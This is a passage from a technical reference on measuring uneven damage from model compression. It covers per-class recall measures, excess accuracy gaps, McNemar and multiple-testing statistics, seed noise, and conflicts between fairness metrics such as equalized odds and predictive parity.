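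A low α does not show that classes have become more equal, either. When Good and colleagues removed half of a network's weights at random, the average variance of its class recalls rose from 0.0038 to 0.1504. By this reference's calculation, the typical distance from the mean rose from about 6 points to about 39. Yet α was negative, because classes that started above average tended to end up below it, and vice versa. The slope measures whether the old pattern of inequality became stronger, so it misses a new pattern.

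### The excess accuracy gap

Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, measure how many more points a group lost than the dataset as a whole:

excess accuracy gap = (r − r′) − (A − A′)

They define the excess accuracy gap for any group, with the group's accuracy in place of r. A positive value means the group lost more accuracy than the whole, and a negative value means it lost less or gained. The formula can be rearranged as (r − A) − (r′ − A′), so the gap is the fall in a class's recall balance. It is zero for both X and Y in the two-class example.

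To summarise all the groups, Hashemizadeh and colleagues subtract the smallest drop from the largest:

pairwise maximum = largest (r − r′) − smallest (r − r′)

The pairwise maximum is zero only if every group's accuracy changed by the same amount. Unlike the max-min gap, it compares each group's accuracy in the two models, so it would register X and Y trading places. But it can also be high because one group's accuracy changed much more favourably than the others'. In a test of race prediction from photographs at 92.5% sparsity, ordinary retraining gave a largest excess gap of 3.6 points and a pairwise maximum of 8.8. A method that tries to equalise the training loss across groups gave 3.3 and 16.3. Its largest excess gap was no higher, so the larger pairwise maximum came from a group whose change in accuracy was about 13 points better than that of the whole dataset. The largest excess gap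 is therefore the more suitable measure for anyone mainly concerned with harm, and it is also what Hashemizadeh and colleagues limit when they train pruned networks.

The excess gap is lenient towards large groups, because a large group's own losses pull down the overall accuracy it is compared with. If a group makes up a share p of the test set, then

excess accuracy gap = (1 − p) × (drop in the group − drop in everyone else)

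If a class loses ten points more than the rest, its excess gap is only one point when it has 90% of the examples, but 9.9 points when it has 1%. When class sizes are very unequal, the engineer can compare each class's drop with the drop in all the others combined.

### Why recall balances sum to zero

Good and colleagues prove that if all classes have the same number of test examples, their recall balances add up to zero. Write K for the number of classes. With equal sizes, accuracy is the plain average of the recalls, so the recalls sum to K × A. Then

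Σ (rᵢ − A) = Σ rᵢ − K × A = K × A − K × A = 0

The normalised balances also sum to zero, because each is divided by the same A. When the classes differ in size, the balances sum to zero if each is weighted by its class's share pᵢ of the test set, since Σ pᵢ × rᵢ = A.

Some class always has a negative balance unless all recalls are equal, so a negative balance is not in itself evidence of damage. It only shows where the class stands within the model. The average balance is always zero on balanced data, so engineers have to look at the extremes or the spread instead.

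The excess accuracy gaps also sum to zero, because each is a difference between two balances. If one of ten equally large classes loses 50 points of recall and the other nine do not change, accuracy falls by five points. The failing class then has an excess gap of 45 points, and each of the others has one of −5, which looks like a gain from compression even though its recall is the same as before. A few large relative losses therefore come with many small relative gains, which is the pattern Hooker and colleagues found on ImageNet. The engineer has to check the raw drops in recall to tell real gains from apparent ones.

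With only two equal classes, the balances always have the same magnitude and opposite signs, so their intensification ratios must be identical. The 4/3 in the example shows that the normalised distance grew, but it could not have shown that one class moved further than the other.

### Difference or ratio, recall or error

Here are all the measures applied to the two-class example.

| Measure | Original | Compressed | Verdict |
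|---|---|---|---|
| Recall drop | – | 20 points for both | Equal losses |
| Worst-class recall | 70% (Y) | 50% (Y) | Y worst off throughout |
| Max-min gap | 20 points | 20 points | Inequality unchanged |
| Recall relative to accuracy | X 1.125, Y 0.875 | X 1.167, Y 0.833 | Inequality grew |
| Recall balance | X +10, Y −10 | X +10, Y −10 | Inequality unchanged |
| Normalised recall balance | X +1/8, Y −1/8 | X +1/6, Y −1/6 | Inequality grew |
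| Intensification ratio and α | – | 4/3 | Inequality grew |
| Excess accuracy gap and pairwise maximum | – | 0 | Equal losses |
| Error rate | X 10%, Y 30% | X 30%, Y 50% | X tripled, Y rose by two thirds |

These verdicts depend on whether one subtracts or divides, and on whether one counts the class members the model finds or those it misses.

| Comparison of X and Y | Using recall | Using error rate |
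|---|---|---|
| Difference | 20 points before and after | 20 points before and after |
| Ratio | 1.29 before, 1.40 after (wider) | 3.00 before, 1.67 after (narrower) |

Differences can be computed from either recall or error rate, because the 1 in "1 − recall" cancels. It does not cancel in ratios. When two classes lose the same number of points of recall, the ratio of the higher recall to the lower always rises, and the ratio of the higher error rate to the lower always falls. Equal losses in points therefore look worse for the weaker class on a ratio of recalls and worse for the stronger class on a ratio of errors.

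Public health researchers have the same problem when they compare, for example, vaccination rates between rich and poor. *On the Choice of Health Inequality Measure for the Longitudinal Analysis* shows that conclusions from relative measures can depend on whether one counts good health or ill health, and treats the two as different value judgements. The max-min gap gives the same size of inequality either way, a property the paper calls the "mirror" condition. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, note that researchers had not agreed on whether relative or absolute measures are more meaningful. Reviews typically recommend presenting both, according to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*.

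Real data from studies of compressed speech recognisers also show conflicts between ratios and differences. These studies measure word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) divides the worst group's error rate by the best group's and tracks the relative change in that ratio. Quantizing a small model to four bits raised the error rate from 9.6% to 12.3% for Canadian accents and from 24.9% to 27.8% for African accents. By this report's calculation, the ratio fell from 2.59 to 2.26, suggesting greater equality, while the gap widened from 15.3 to 15.5 points.

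The conflict is sharper in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, 2026). They removed eight of the 32 layers from the part of a speech model that processes the sound. The gap between the error rates for Black and Asian speakers widened from 13.5 points to 24.5, while the ratio fell from 1.99 to 1.92. Kolluri and colleagues point out that the gap and the ratio diverge by construction when all groups get worse together. They use the worst group's error rate as their main measure and also report the other two.

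The best way to compare recall before and after compression depends on the purpose. A difference in points shows how many more people per hundred the model misses, so it suits cases where each missed person matters equally. A ratio of error rates is more informative for a class that the original model almost never missed. If recall falls from 99% to 97%, the drop is only two points, but the model misses three times as many members, which people who had good reason to rely on it may not expect. A ratio of recalls is more informative for a class that the original model rarely found. A fall from 10% to 5% is only five points and raises the error rate by about a twentieth, but the model finds half as many members.

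### Judging the change or the final level

Recall drops and excess accuracy gaps compare the compressed model with the original, so they leave out any inequality the original already had. Suppose the original recognises 95% of class X and 55% of class Y, and the compressed model does exactly the same. Every drop and every excess gap is zero, which is a perfect score, even though the compressed model's recall is 40 points lower for class Y than for class X.

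The excess gap can even penalise a compressed model for narrowing the gap between classes. Suppose X and Y are equally large, and the compressed model still finds 95% of X but now finds 75% of Y, up from 55%. Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 85%. Recall on X is unchanged while the average rises by ten points, so X's excess gap is +10. If the rule allows an excess gap of only two points, the engineer would have to reject a model that is as good as the original for X and much better for Y.

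Hashemizadeh and colleagues chose this reference point deliberately. They argue that pruning should change accuracy by about the same amount for each group, and write that they do not aim to equalise the pruned model's accuracy across groups because the original may already perform unequally. This is a good choice if the aim is to measure what compression did. It separates the faults of training from those of compression, which different people may have carried out. It also shows whether a fairness audit of the original still holds for the compressed version. A recall gap in the original may also reflect one class being harder to recognise, which compression can hardly be expected to fix.

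The people whom the model classifies deal only with the compressed version. A patient whose disease it misses is no better off because the original would have missed it too. Only the compressed model's own performance shows whether it is good enough for them. Kolluri and colleagues treat a speech system as usable if its overall word error rate is at most 40%. With six layers removed, their system met that limit overall, at 32.0%, but exceeded it for Black speakers, the group it served worst, at 42.8%.

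A class's recall after compression does not show whether compression caused its errors. A class with 50% recall may have had 50% before compression, in which case a less compressed model would not help, or it may have had 90%. The engineer needs the change in recall to distinguish these cases, and the final recall to decide whether the result is acceptable. None of the formulas supplies an acceptable level, so it has to be based on how the classifier will be used, such as the share of cancers a clinic can accept missing.

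An engineer who compresses a model in several steps should compare each version with the original model. If they prune, quantize and prune again, comparing each version only with the previous one, they could accept an excess loss of two points at each step and end up with a class that has lost six points more than the model as a whole.

### A short set to report

The basis of any report should be a table of recall for every class, before and after compression, with the number of test examples in each. Readers can compute every measure in this section from it. Four figures then bring out what a reader could miss in a long table:

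| Figure | Two-class example | Reason to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-class recall, before and after | 70% to 50% (Y) | Gives the level of service for the class the model recognises least |
| Largest excess accuracy gap, beside the overall drop | 0 beside 20 points | Picks out a class that lost more than the rest, without letting a zero pass for no loss |
| Max-min gap, before and after | 20 to 20 points | Keeps inequality inherited from the original in view |
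| Largest multiple by which a class's error rate rose | 3 (X) | Catches harm to classes that the original rarely missed |

The report should name the class behind each figure, since the four figures may come from different classes, as they do here. With hundreds of classes, adding the average recall of the lowest few per cent helps keep one unusual class from determining the result. If a class's error rate was zero before compression, the multiple is undefined, and the engineer should give the number of new misses instead.

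The intensification ratio and α suit research that compares pruning methods across many networks. They are less useful for deciding about one model, because a class's recall can fall sharply without changing α much. The engineer should choose the measures before seeing the results, as Kolluri and colleagues did, because otherwise it would be easy to find one that makes the compressed model look fair.

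## Separating real losses from chance

After compression, some classes will show lower recall and others higher, even if compression did no damage. Part of this variation comes from the test set, which is only a sample of the images the model will be used on, so measured recall differs a little from true recall. The rest comes from random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the training data. These depend on the seed, so networks trained from different seeds have slightly different recall for each class.

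An engineer checking whether a particular compressed network has lower recall on a class than its original needs to account only for chance variation in the test set. Attributing the loss to compression, or predicting what will happen when the team retrains, also requires accounting for variation between training seeds.

### How exact a measured recall is

The standard error of a recall r measured on n examples is the typical distance between measured and true recall:

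standard error = √(r(1 − r) / n)

Engineers often take r plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval, meaning a range that would contain the true recall for about 95 test sets in 100. That shortcut fails at the extremes. If a model finds all 50 members of a class, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

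For 50 correct out of 50 it runs from 92.9% to 100%. For a measured recall of 80%, the figures are:

| Test examples in the class | Standard error | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 67.0% to 88.8% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 71.1% to 86.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 77.4% to 82.4% |

With ImageNet's 50 images per class, the recall for a single class is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many images.

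### Comparing the models image by image

Suppose a class has 100 test images, of which the original recognises 80 and the compressed model 70. The two Wilson intervals, 71.1% to 86.7% and 60.4% to 78.1%, overlap, and it would be easy to conclude that the drop could be chance. But both models saw the same images, so the engineer can count how often they differ:

| | Compressed right | Compressed wrong |
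|---|---|---|
| Original right | 68 | 12 |
| Original wrong | 2 | 18 |

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the 14 images that exactly one model gets right. If the two models have the same true recall, each of these images is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more losses in 14 tosses is 0.65%, or 1.3% if the engineer also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if true recall is the same.

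With b images that only the original gets right and c that only the compressed model gets right, the usual approximation is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The approximation is poor for small counts, so *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) compares classifiers with the exact coin-toss calculation when b + c is below 25. Most single classes will have counts below that limit.

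Treating the two recalls as separate measurements gives a much weaker test. The standard error of their difference would be 6.1 points, so a ten-point drop would have a p-value of about 0.10. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that, if there is no real change, the variance of the paired difference is the flip rate (the share of examples on which exactly one model is right) divided by n. For a language model with about 50% accuracy and a flip rate of 10%, ignoring the pairing makes the variance five times too large.

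Pairing helps less when the models disagree more. With 20 losses and 10 gains, recall would fall from 80% to 70%, but the p-value would be 0.099, no better than from comparing the two recalls separately. The comparison should therefore use the compressed model's own parent wherever possible.

The flip rate, the share of answers that change between right and wrong, is not evidence of harm by itself. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same language model on other hardware or with other software, rounding flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers. They then tested quantized versions on 25,282 questions. Storing the weights and intermediate results as 8-bit floating-point numbers flipped 8.71% of the answers and left accuracy unchanged. Using 8-bit numbers for the model's attention calculations and its memory of earlier text flipped 9.03% and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points (p = 0.00002).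 The two flip rates are nearly the same, but only the second version clearly lost more correct answers than it gained.

A small class gives a large p-value almost regardless of how compression affected it, so a large p-value does not show that a class is safe. With four losses and no gains, the one-sided p-value, which counts only losses, is 0.0625, so a class with fewer than five flips can't reach significance at 0.05. To show that a loss is small, the engineer has to choose a margin in advance and check that the upper end of a 90% interval for the loss lies below it. In the example, the interval runs from about 4 to 16 points, so the loss is real, but the data can't show that it is smaller than ten points.

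Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model was as good as its original and found that none had declared a numerical margin in advance. Singh also gives a formula for the number of examples needed:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate / margin²

Singh offers it for two-sided equivalence, where the test has to rule out gains as well as losses. By this reference's own calculation, the formula would then succeed only about 60% of the time for truly equal models, and not the stated 80%. For the one-sided question of whether a class has lost more than the margin, 80% is right. Kübler and colleagues' formula for the power of their test gives the same n for detecting a real loss of that size, so one table serves both purposes:

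| Loss that matters | Examples needed, 10% flip rate | Examples needed, 20% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 124 |
| 5 points | 248 | 495 |
| 2 points | 1,546 | 3,092 |

### Noise from training

Using more test images does not reduce the variation caused by the random seed used in training. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network 50 times to predict income from census data. They measured fairness as the average of two gaps between men and women, one in recall and one in false alarms. This average varied widely between runs, while overall performance barely changed. The variation remained when they changed only the order of the training data, but most of it disappeared when they changed only the initial weights. Results for under-represented groups varied most, because the network's predictions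 for them are the most sensitive to the examples it saw last.

Compression that includes further training, as pruning usually does, therefore adds this noise to any damage the compression itself causes. Quantizing a finished network involves no retraining, but its results can also vary by chance. Singh compared two 4-bit quantization methods that both use a small sample of text to choose how to round the weights. In five of eight comparisons, drawing a different sample from the same source reversed which method scored higher.

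In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) compared the effects of the random seed and compression in a speech recogniser, where compression meant feeding the language model fewer units of sound per second without changing the number of weights. After fine-tuning on 460 hours of speech, word error rates for Black speakers, the group the model served worst, spanned 4.68 points across six seeds. The usual interval, which comes from resampling the test recordings of one run, was only 1.76 points wide. In a balanced comparison of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups and compression for 8.3%. For the gender and age gaps, compression accounted for about 90%. The seed's dominance mostly disappeared with 960 hours of more varied speech, so the size of seed noise in one system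 is a poor guide to its size in another.

The same experiment shows that the two kinds of noise are separate. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their accent test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the interval from resampling recordings became nine times narrower. Their measure was the worst group's error rate divided by the best group's, and its standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. Ordinary validation did not reveal the unstable seeds either. The six runs differed by 0.04 points of word error rate on held-out speech of the kind used in training, but by 8.57 points on recordings from another source.

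Two runs that differ only in their seed will usually have recalls within 2.77σ of each other, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. If σ is two points for a class, a difference between two single runs has to exceed 5.5 points to be larger than seeds alone would usually produce.

### The ImageNet study of 2019

Hooker and colleagues dealt with seed noise by training 30 networks for each setting. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they took every network's recall balance (recall minus overall accuracy), which gave 30 numbers for the original networks and 30 for the compressed ones. They compared the two sets with Welch's t-test:

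t = (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁²/30 + s₀²/30)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the averages for the original and compressed networks, and s₀ and s₁ are the standard deviations across seeds. Welch's version of the t-test does not assume that both sets vary equally. Hooker and colleagues counted a class as changed if its p-value was at most 0.05. With 30 networks on each side, that requires a t of about 2 or more in either direction.

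The paper contains two sets of counts. The acknowledgements thank a reviewer for improvements to the class-level measure, so the appendix may hold the older set. The last column is this reference's own calculation from the appendix counts. It divides 50, the number of classes that would pass by chance if none had changed, by the number that did pass.

| Setting | Accuracy | Classes changed (appendix) | Classes changed (main text) | Chance count as a share |
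|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – | – | – |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.65% | 58 | 53 | 86% |
| 8-bit integers throughout | 76.46% | 119 | 113 | 42% |
| 8-bit weights, ranges set while running | 76.10% | 144 | 121 | 35% |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 69 | 74% |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 145 | 29% |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 317 | 13% |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 582 | 8% |

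A threshold of 0.05 flags about one unchanged class in 20, or about 50 in 1,000. The 58 classes flagged with 16-bit numbers are what one would expect if storing the weights that way had no effect. The 68 flagged at 30% sparsity are slightly above the range of about 37 to 63 that chance would usually give if the 1,000 tests were independent. The tests are not independent, because similar classes compete for labels, so chance results cluster and the count varies more. Either way, most of the 68 could be false alarms.

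Chance alone cannot explain the count of 637 classes at 90% sparsity. Even if the test caught every class that had really changed, about 618 real changes would be needed to reach that count, by this reference's own calculation. The same calculation gives about 126 real changes at 50% sparsity and 339 at 70%. The main-text counts give slightly smaller numbers but support the same conclusions.

The expected count of 50 assumes that the compressed and original networks are independent. If Hooker and colleagues had quantized the 30 baseline networks themselves, each quantized network would have shared some of its original's chance variation. Welch's test treats the two groups as independent, so it would have overestimated the noise in the difference between them. With a correlation of 0.5 between each original and its quantized copy, the test would flag only about five of 1,000 unchanged classes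 as significant, and with a correlation of 0.9 practically none. A count of 58 would then be strong evidence of real change.

The networks were probably trained separately, since many images were flagged even for 16-bit storage and the 2020 follow-up by Hooker and colleagues describes the compressed and uncompressed networks as independently trained. But the 2019 paper says only that networks were quantized after training, not which trained networks were used. The expected count of 50 is therefore probably right for quantization. It is certainly right for pruning, because every network there started from new random weights.

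A class can pass the test with only a small change in recall. If its recall varies by three points between seeds, an average shift of about 1.6 points is enough, which is less than one image in 50. The 637 classes also include some that gained relative to the model as a whole, although the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

All the networks were tested on the same 50 images per class. Training 30 networks averages out the variation from random seeds but not from the choice of test images, so some of the shifts would be smaller or would vanish with 50 new images per class. The results show that pruning changes recall on this test set, and it is reasonable to expect the large changes to appear on new images too.

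Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization does far less uneven damage than pruning, partly because all three quantization methods changed fewer classes than pruning to 50% sparsity did. But the methods also reduced accuracy by different amounts. Using 8-bit integers throughout and pruning to 30% sparsity both left accuracy at 76.46%, and at that accuracy quantization changed 119 classes and pruning changed 68. The difference at 50% sparsity may therefore arise mostly because pruning half the weights reduces accuracy more.

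Of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the appendix lists one as changed at 30% sparsity, one at 50%, none at 70% and two at 90%. Ten independent tests at the 0.05 level produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time and at least two 9% of the time, so these counts are weak evidence that any class really changed.

### Correcting for many tests

Common ways to limit false alarms when testing many classes include the Bonferroni correction and Holm's method. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 0.05 becomes 0.005 for ten classes and 0.00005 for 1,000. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real losses. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and, for ten classes, compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

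The false-discovery-rate method of Benjamini and Hochberg controls something else, the expected share of false alarms among the classes it flags. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/10, finds the largest k that passes, and flags that class and every class with a smaller p-value. Suppose that ten classes have been tested and the five smallest p-values are these:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | False-discovery threshold |
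|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
| 0.0120 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 |
| 0.0180 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 |
| 0.0300 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |

An uncorrected test flags all five classes, Bonferroni flags one, Holm two, and the false-discovery method four. The last column of the ImageNet table can be read as the false-discovery rate an engineer would have to accept to keep every flagged class. That rate is 8% for the 637 classes at 90% sparsity and 74% for the 68 at 30% sparsity. The method's guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or tend to move together, and competing classes can violate this assumption.

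Every correction for multiple testing makes real losses harder to detect, and for a fairness check a missed loss may be worse than a false alarm. With one original and one compressed network, 50 images per class and a Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 classes, a class that gained no correct predictions would have to lose 15 to be flagged, so a 28-point drop in recall would be missed. The false-discovery method is therefore better for choosing which classes to investigate, since further testing can clear the false alarms. Holm's method suits a final decision on a few classes chosen beforehand, where one false alarm could lead to the rejection of a sound model.

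Kübler and colleagues describe another option, the max drop test, which asks whether the single worst loss is larger than the worst loss chance would produce. They use it for sets of benchmark tasks, but it works equally well for classes. For each class the engineer computes

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and notes the largest value. A computer then replaces every flip in every class with a coin toss, records the largest z, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions whose largest z is at least as big as the real one. In their simulations, this test was the most sensitive when only one task had become worse, while pooling all the flips worked best when the damage was spread across tasks.

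### Why the largest gap is inflated

Comparing the largest and smallest of many noisy numbers exaggerates the real differences between them. Suppose that compression has no real effect on any of 100 classes, that each class has 100 test images, and that 20% of the images flip between correct and incorrect. Each class's change in recall then has a standard deviation of √(0.20/100), or about 4.5 points. By chance alone, the expected gap between the largest loss and the largest gain is about five standard deviations, or 22 points, and the worst class would appear to have lost about 11 points.

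| Number of classes | Expected gap between changes, 100 images each | Expected gap between changes, 1,000 images each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 13.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 22.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 1,000 | 29.0 points | 9.2 points |

Chance also inflates the max-min gap within one model. If 100 classes all have a true recall of 80% and 100 test images each, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured recall is about 20 points.

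Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that chance variation inflates all the common summaries of group differences, including the max-min gap, the max-min ratio and the average distance from the mean. In their simulations of 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, every measure came out too high on average, and the excess grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore look less fair by language than by age just because the test data contain 40 languages but only 15 age bands.

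The variance of recall across groups is easier to correct than the gap, because the excess has a simple formula. Lum and colleagues subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance:

corrected variance = observed variance of the recalls − average of (standard error)²

This also works for changes in recall if the standard errors are those of the changes. In the example with 100 classes, noise contributes a variance of 20 squared points. If the observed changes have a standard deviation of 6 points, their variance is 36, which leaves 16 for real differences, or a standard deviation of 4 points.

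Resampling the test data, known as bootstrapping, does not remove the excess, because each resampled test set keeps the noise of the original and adds more from the resampling. In simulations where all the groups were truly equal, the usual 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero in 1,000 trials, even with the correction above. After Lum and colleagues subtracted both sources of noise, the intervals contained the true variance in 93% to 99.7% of trials.

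Another test used a classifier trained on census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in recall by race and age, but the corrected intervals included zero. One age group made up only 0.1% of the test data, so the data are insufficient to determine whether the model treats the groups equally.

### A procedure

1. **Fix the rules before seeing any results.** The engineer writes down the classes and groups to test, the measure, the largest acceptable loss and the correction. The rules should also name the training step at which the final network is saved, because Ganesh and colleagues found that fairness can change considerably from one pass through the data to the next.

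2. **Check the class sizes.** For a ten-point loss and a flip rate of 20%, a class needs at least 124 test examples, and about 340 with a Bonferroni correction for 100 classes. If a class is too small, the engineer can collect more examples or combine it with a closely related class. Otherwise the report should list it as untested, not as passed.

3. **Train several networks.** Five originals and five compressed networks are a sensible minimum. There are 252 ways to divide ten networks into two sets of five, so the most extreme division has a p-value of 0.4%. With three of each there are only 20 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 5%. Good and colleagues pruned the same 30 trained networks at every level of sparsity, which lets an analyst compare each pruned network with its own parent and removes much of the seed noise. An engineer who can afford only one compressed network can still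 test whether that network is worse than its parent, but not whether compression would do the same again.

4. **Test each class on the network intended for release.** This means counting losses and gains against the original, running the exact McNemar test and applying the chosen correction. The table of results should give the interval for each loss beside its p-value.

5. **Run a permutation check on the largest loss.** The engineer shuffles the labels "original" and "compressed" among whole networks, recomputes the largest average loss of any class, and repeats this for every possible division or for several thousand random ones. If the real value is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, seeds alone are an unlikely explanation. Moving whole networks keeps the links between competing classes intact, and using the largest loss each time allows for the number of classes. If each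 pruned network has its own parent, the shuffle should only swap labels within pairs, and six pairs are then needed for a smallest p-value below 2%.

6. **Measure the flagged classes again on new images.** The class with the largest loss was probably also unlucky, so its loss will usually be smaller the second time. The second measurement is the one to compare with the acceptable loss. If its interval extends on both sides of that limit, the class needs more test images before anyone can say whether it passes.

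## Choosing between fairness metrics that disagree

An engineer who knows that compression changed a model's results by more than chance still has to decide whom the change harmed. The common fairness metrics often lead to different conclusions about the same model. They conflict mainly when a personal attribute such as sex varies within classes, because each group then contains people with different true labels and the model can make different kinds of errors on them.

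### Five metrics and the cells they use

Take a classifier that gives one of two answers, positive or negative. Its confusion matrix for one group has four cells:

| True class | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | True positives (TP) | False negatives (FN) |
| Negative | False positives (FP) | True negatives (TN) |

The false positive rate is the share of truly negative people whom the model labels positive. The base rate is the share of a group that is truly positive. Each of the five metrics below requires some quantity to be equal in every group.

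| Metric | What must be equal | Cells used |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parity | Accuracy, (TP + TN) / everyone | All four |
| Demographic parity | Share labelled positive, (TP + FP) / everyone | Left column against the total |
| Equal opportunity | Recall on the favourable class, TP / (TP + FN) | Top row |
| Equalized odds | Recall, and the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN) | Each row separately |
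| Predictive parity | Precision, TP / (TP + FP) | Left column |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed replacing demographic parity with equalized odds or equal opportunity, for two reasons. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without ill will if the lender has little training data on the second group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups' base rates differ, because a perfect classifier selects each group at its base rate, while equalized odds always allows one.

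Equal opportunity is a weaker condition than equalized odds. It requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group, but sets no condition for people who would default. In medicine, the "favourable" class is usually the disease, since a positive label leads to treatment.

With more than two classes, the engineer can compute recall and the false positive rate for each class against all the others. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (Sheng, Zhang and Diao, 2025) uses a stricter version of equalized odds that takes the largest gap between any two groups across all combinations of true and predicted class. Ten classes give 100 combinations, so chance alone will produce some large gaps.

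### Why the metrics cannot all hold at once

Suppose a group has base rate p. For every true positive, a model with a given precision produces (1 − precision) / precision false positives. The true positives make up p × recall of the group, and the truly negative people make up 1 − p. Dividing the false positives by the number of truly negative people gives

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

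*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to show that the metrics conflict. If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, only the identity's first factor differs between them. Their false positive rates must therefore differ, unless the model produces no false positives or has zero recall.

For example, a disease might affect half of the 1,000 people in group X and a fifth of the 1,000 people in group Y.

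| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 500 | 200 |
| Ill people the model finds | 400 | 160 |
| Healthy people it labels ill | 100 | 40 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Share labelled ill | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 92% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails the other three metrics. An engineer could equalize the false positive rates by letting the model raise 160 false alarms in group Y, but precision there would fall to 50%. Alternatively, the engineer could cut the false positive rate in group X to 5% and keep precision at 80%. The model would then find only 100 of the 500 ill people in group X, so recall there would fall to 20%.

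Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally precise for both groups. Both claims were correct, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended within two years, and with those different rates, an equally precise score had to have unequal error rates.

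Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that output probabilities. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. The first is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 are truly positive. The second is that truly positive people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that truly negative people do too.

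The reason takes only a line of algebra. Write x for the average score of truly positive people and y for that of truly negative people. Calibrated scores average out to the base rate, so

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, and therefore y = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless x is 1 and y is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can nearly meet all three conditions only if it comes close to one of the two exceptions.

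Despite these results, a model can satisfy equalized odds if the engineer accepts unequal precision, and Chouldechova considers this the better choice in at least some cases. The gap in precision may also be moderate. With COMPAS's base rates and a precision of 59.1% for white defendants, equal recall and equal false positive rates would require a precision of about 70% for Black defendants, by this reference's calculation. Keeping both precision and false positive rates equal would be much worse, because the score would have to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend.

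The impossibility results are also not a reason to accept harm from compression. The original and compressed models classify the same people, so the base rates stay the same. If compression leaves each group's recall and false positive rate unchanged, then precision, accuracy and the share labelled positive do not change either. The original model may have to fail some of the metrics, but it is mathematically possible for the compressed model to do no worse on them.

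### Blond men and women in CelebA

Hooker and colleagues' 2020 study shows how far the metrics can diverge for a classifier that labels celebrities as blond or not blond. Its appendix gives error rates for the original networks and for networks at 95% sparsity, each averaged over ten networks. The last two rows below are this reference's own calculations from those rates.

| Measure | Men, original | Men, pruned | Women, original | Women, pruned |
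|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.37% | 2.95% | 7.15% | 8.92% |
| False positive rate | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.39% |
| Recall on blond people | 37.4% | 32.1% | 80.9% | 73.2% |
| Share labelled blond | 1.8% | 2.1% | 19.7% | 18.3% |
| Precision of the label "blond" | 49% | 36% | 83% | 81% |

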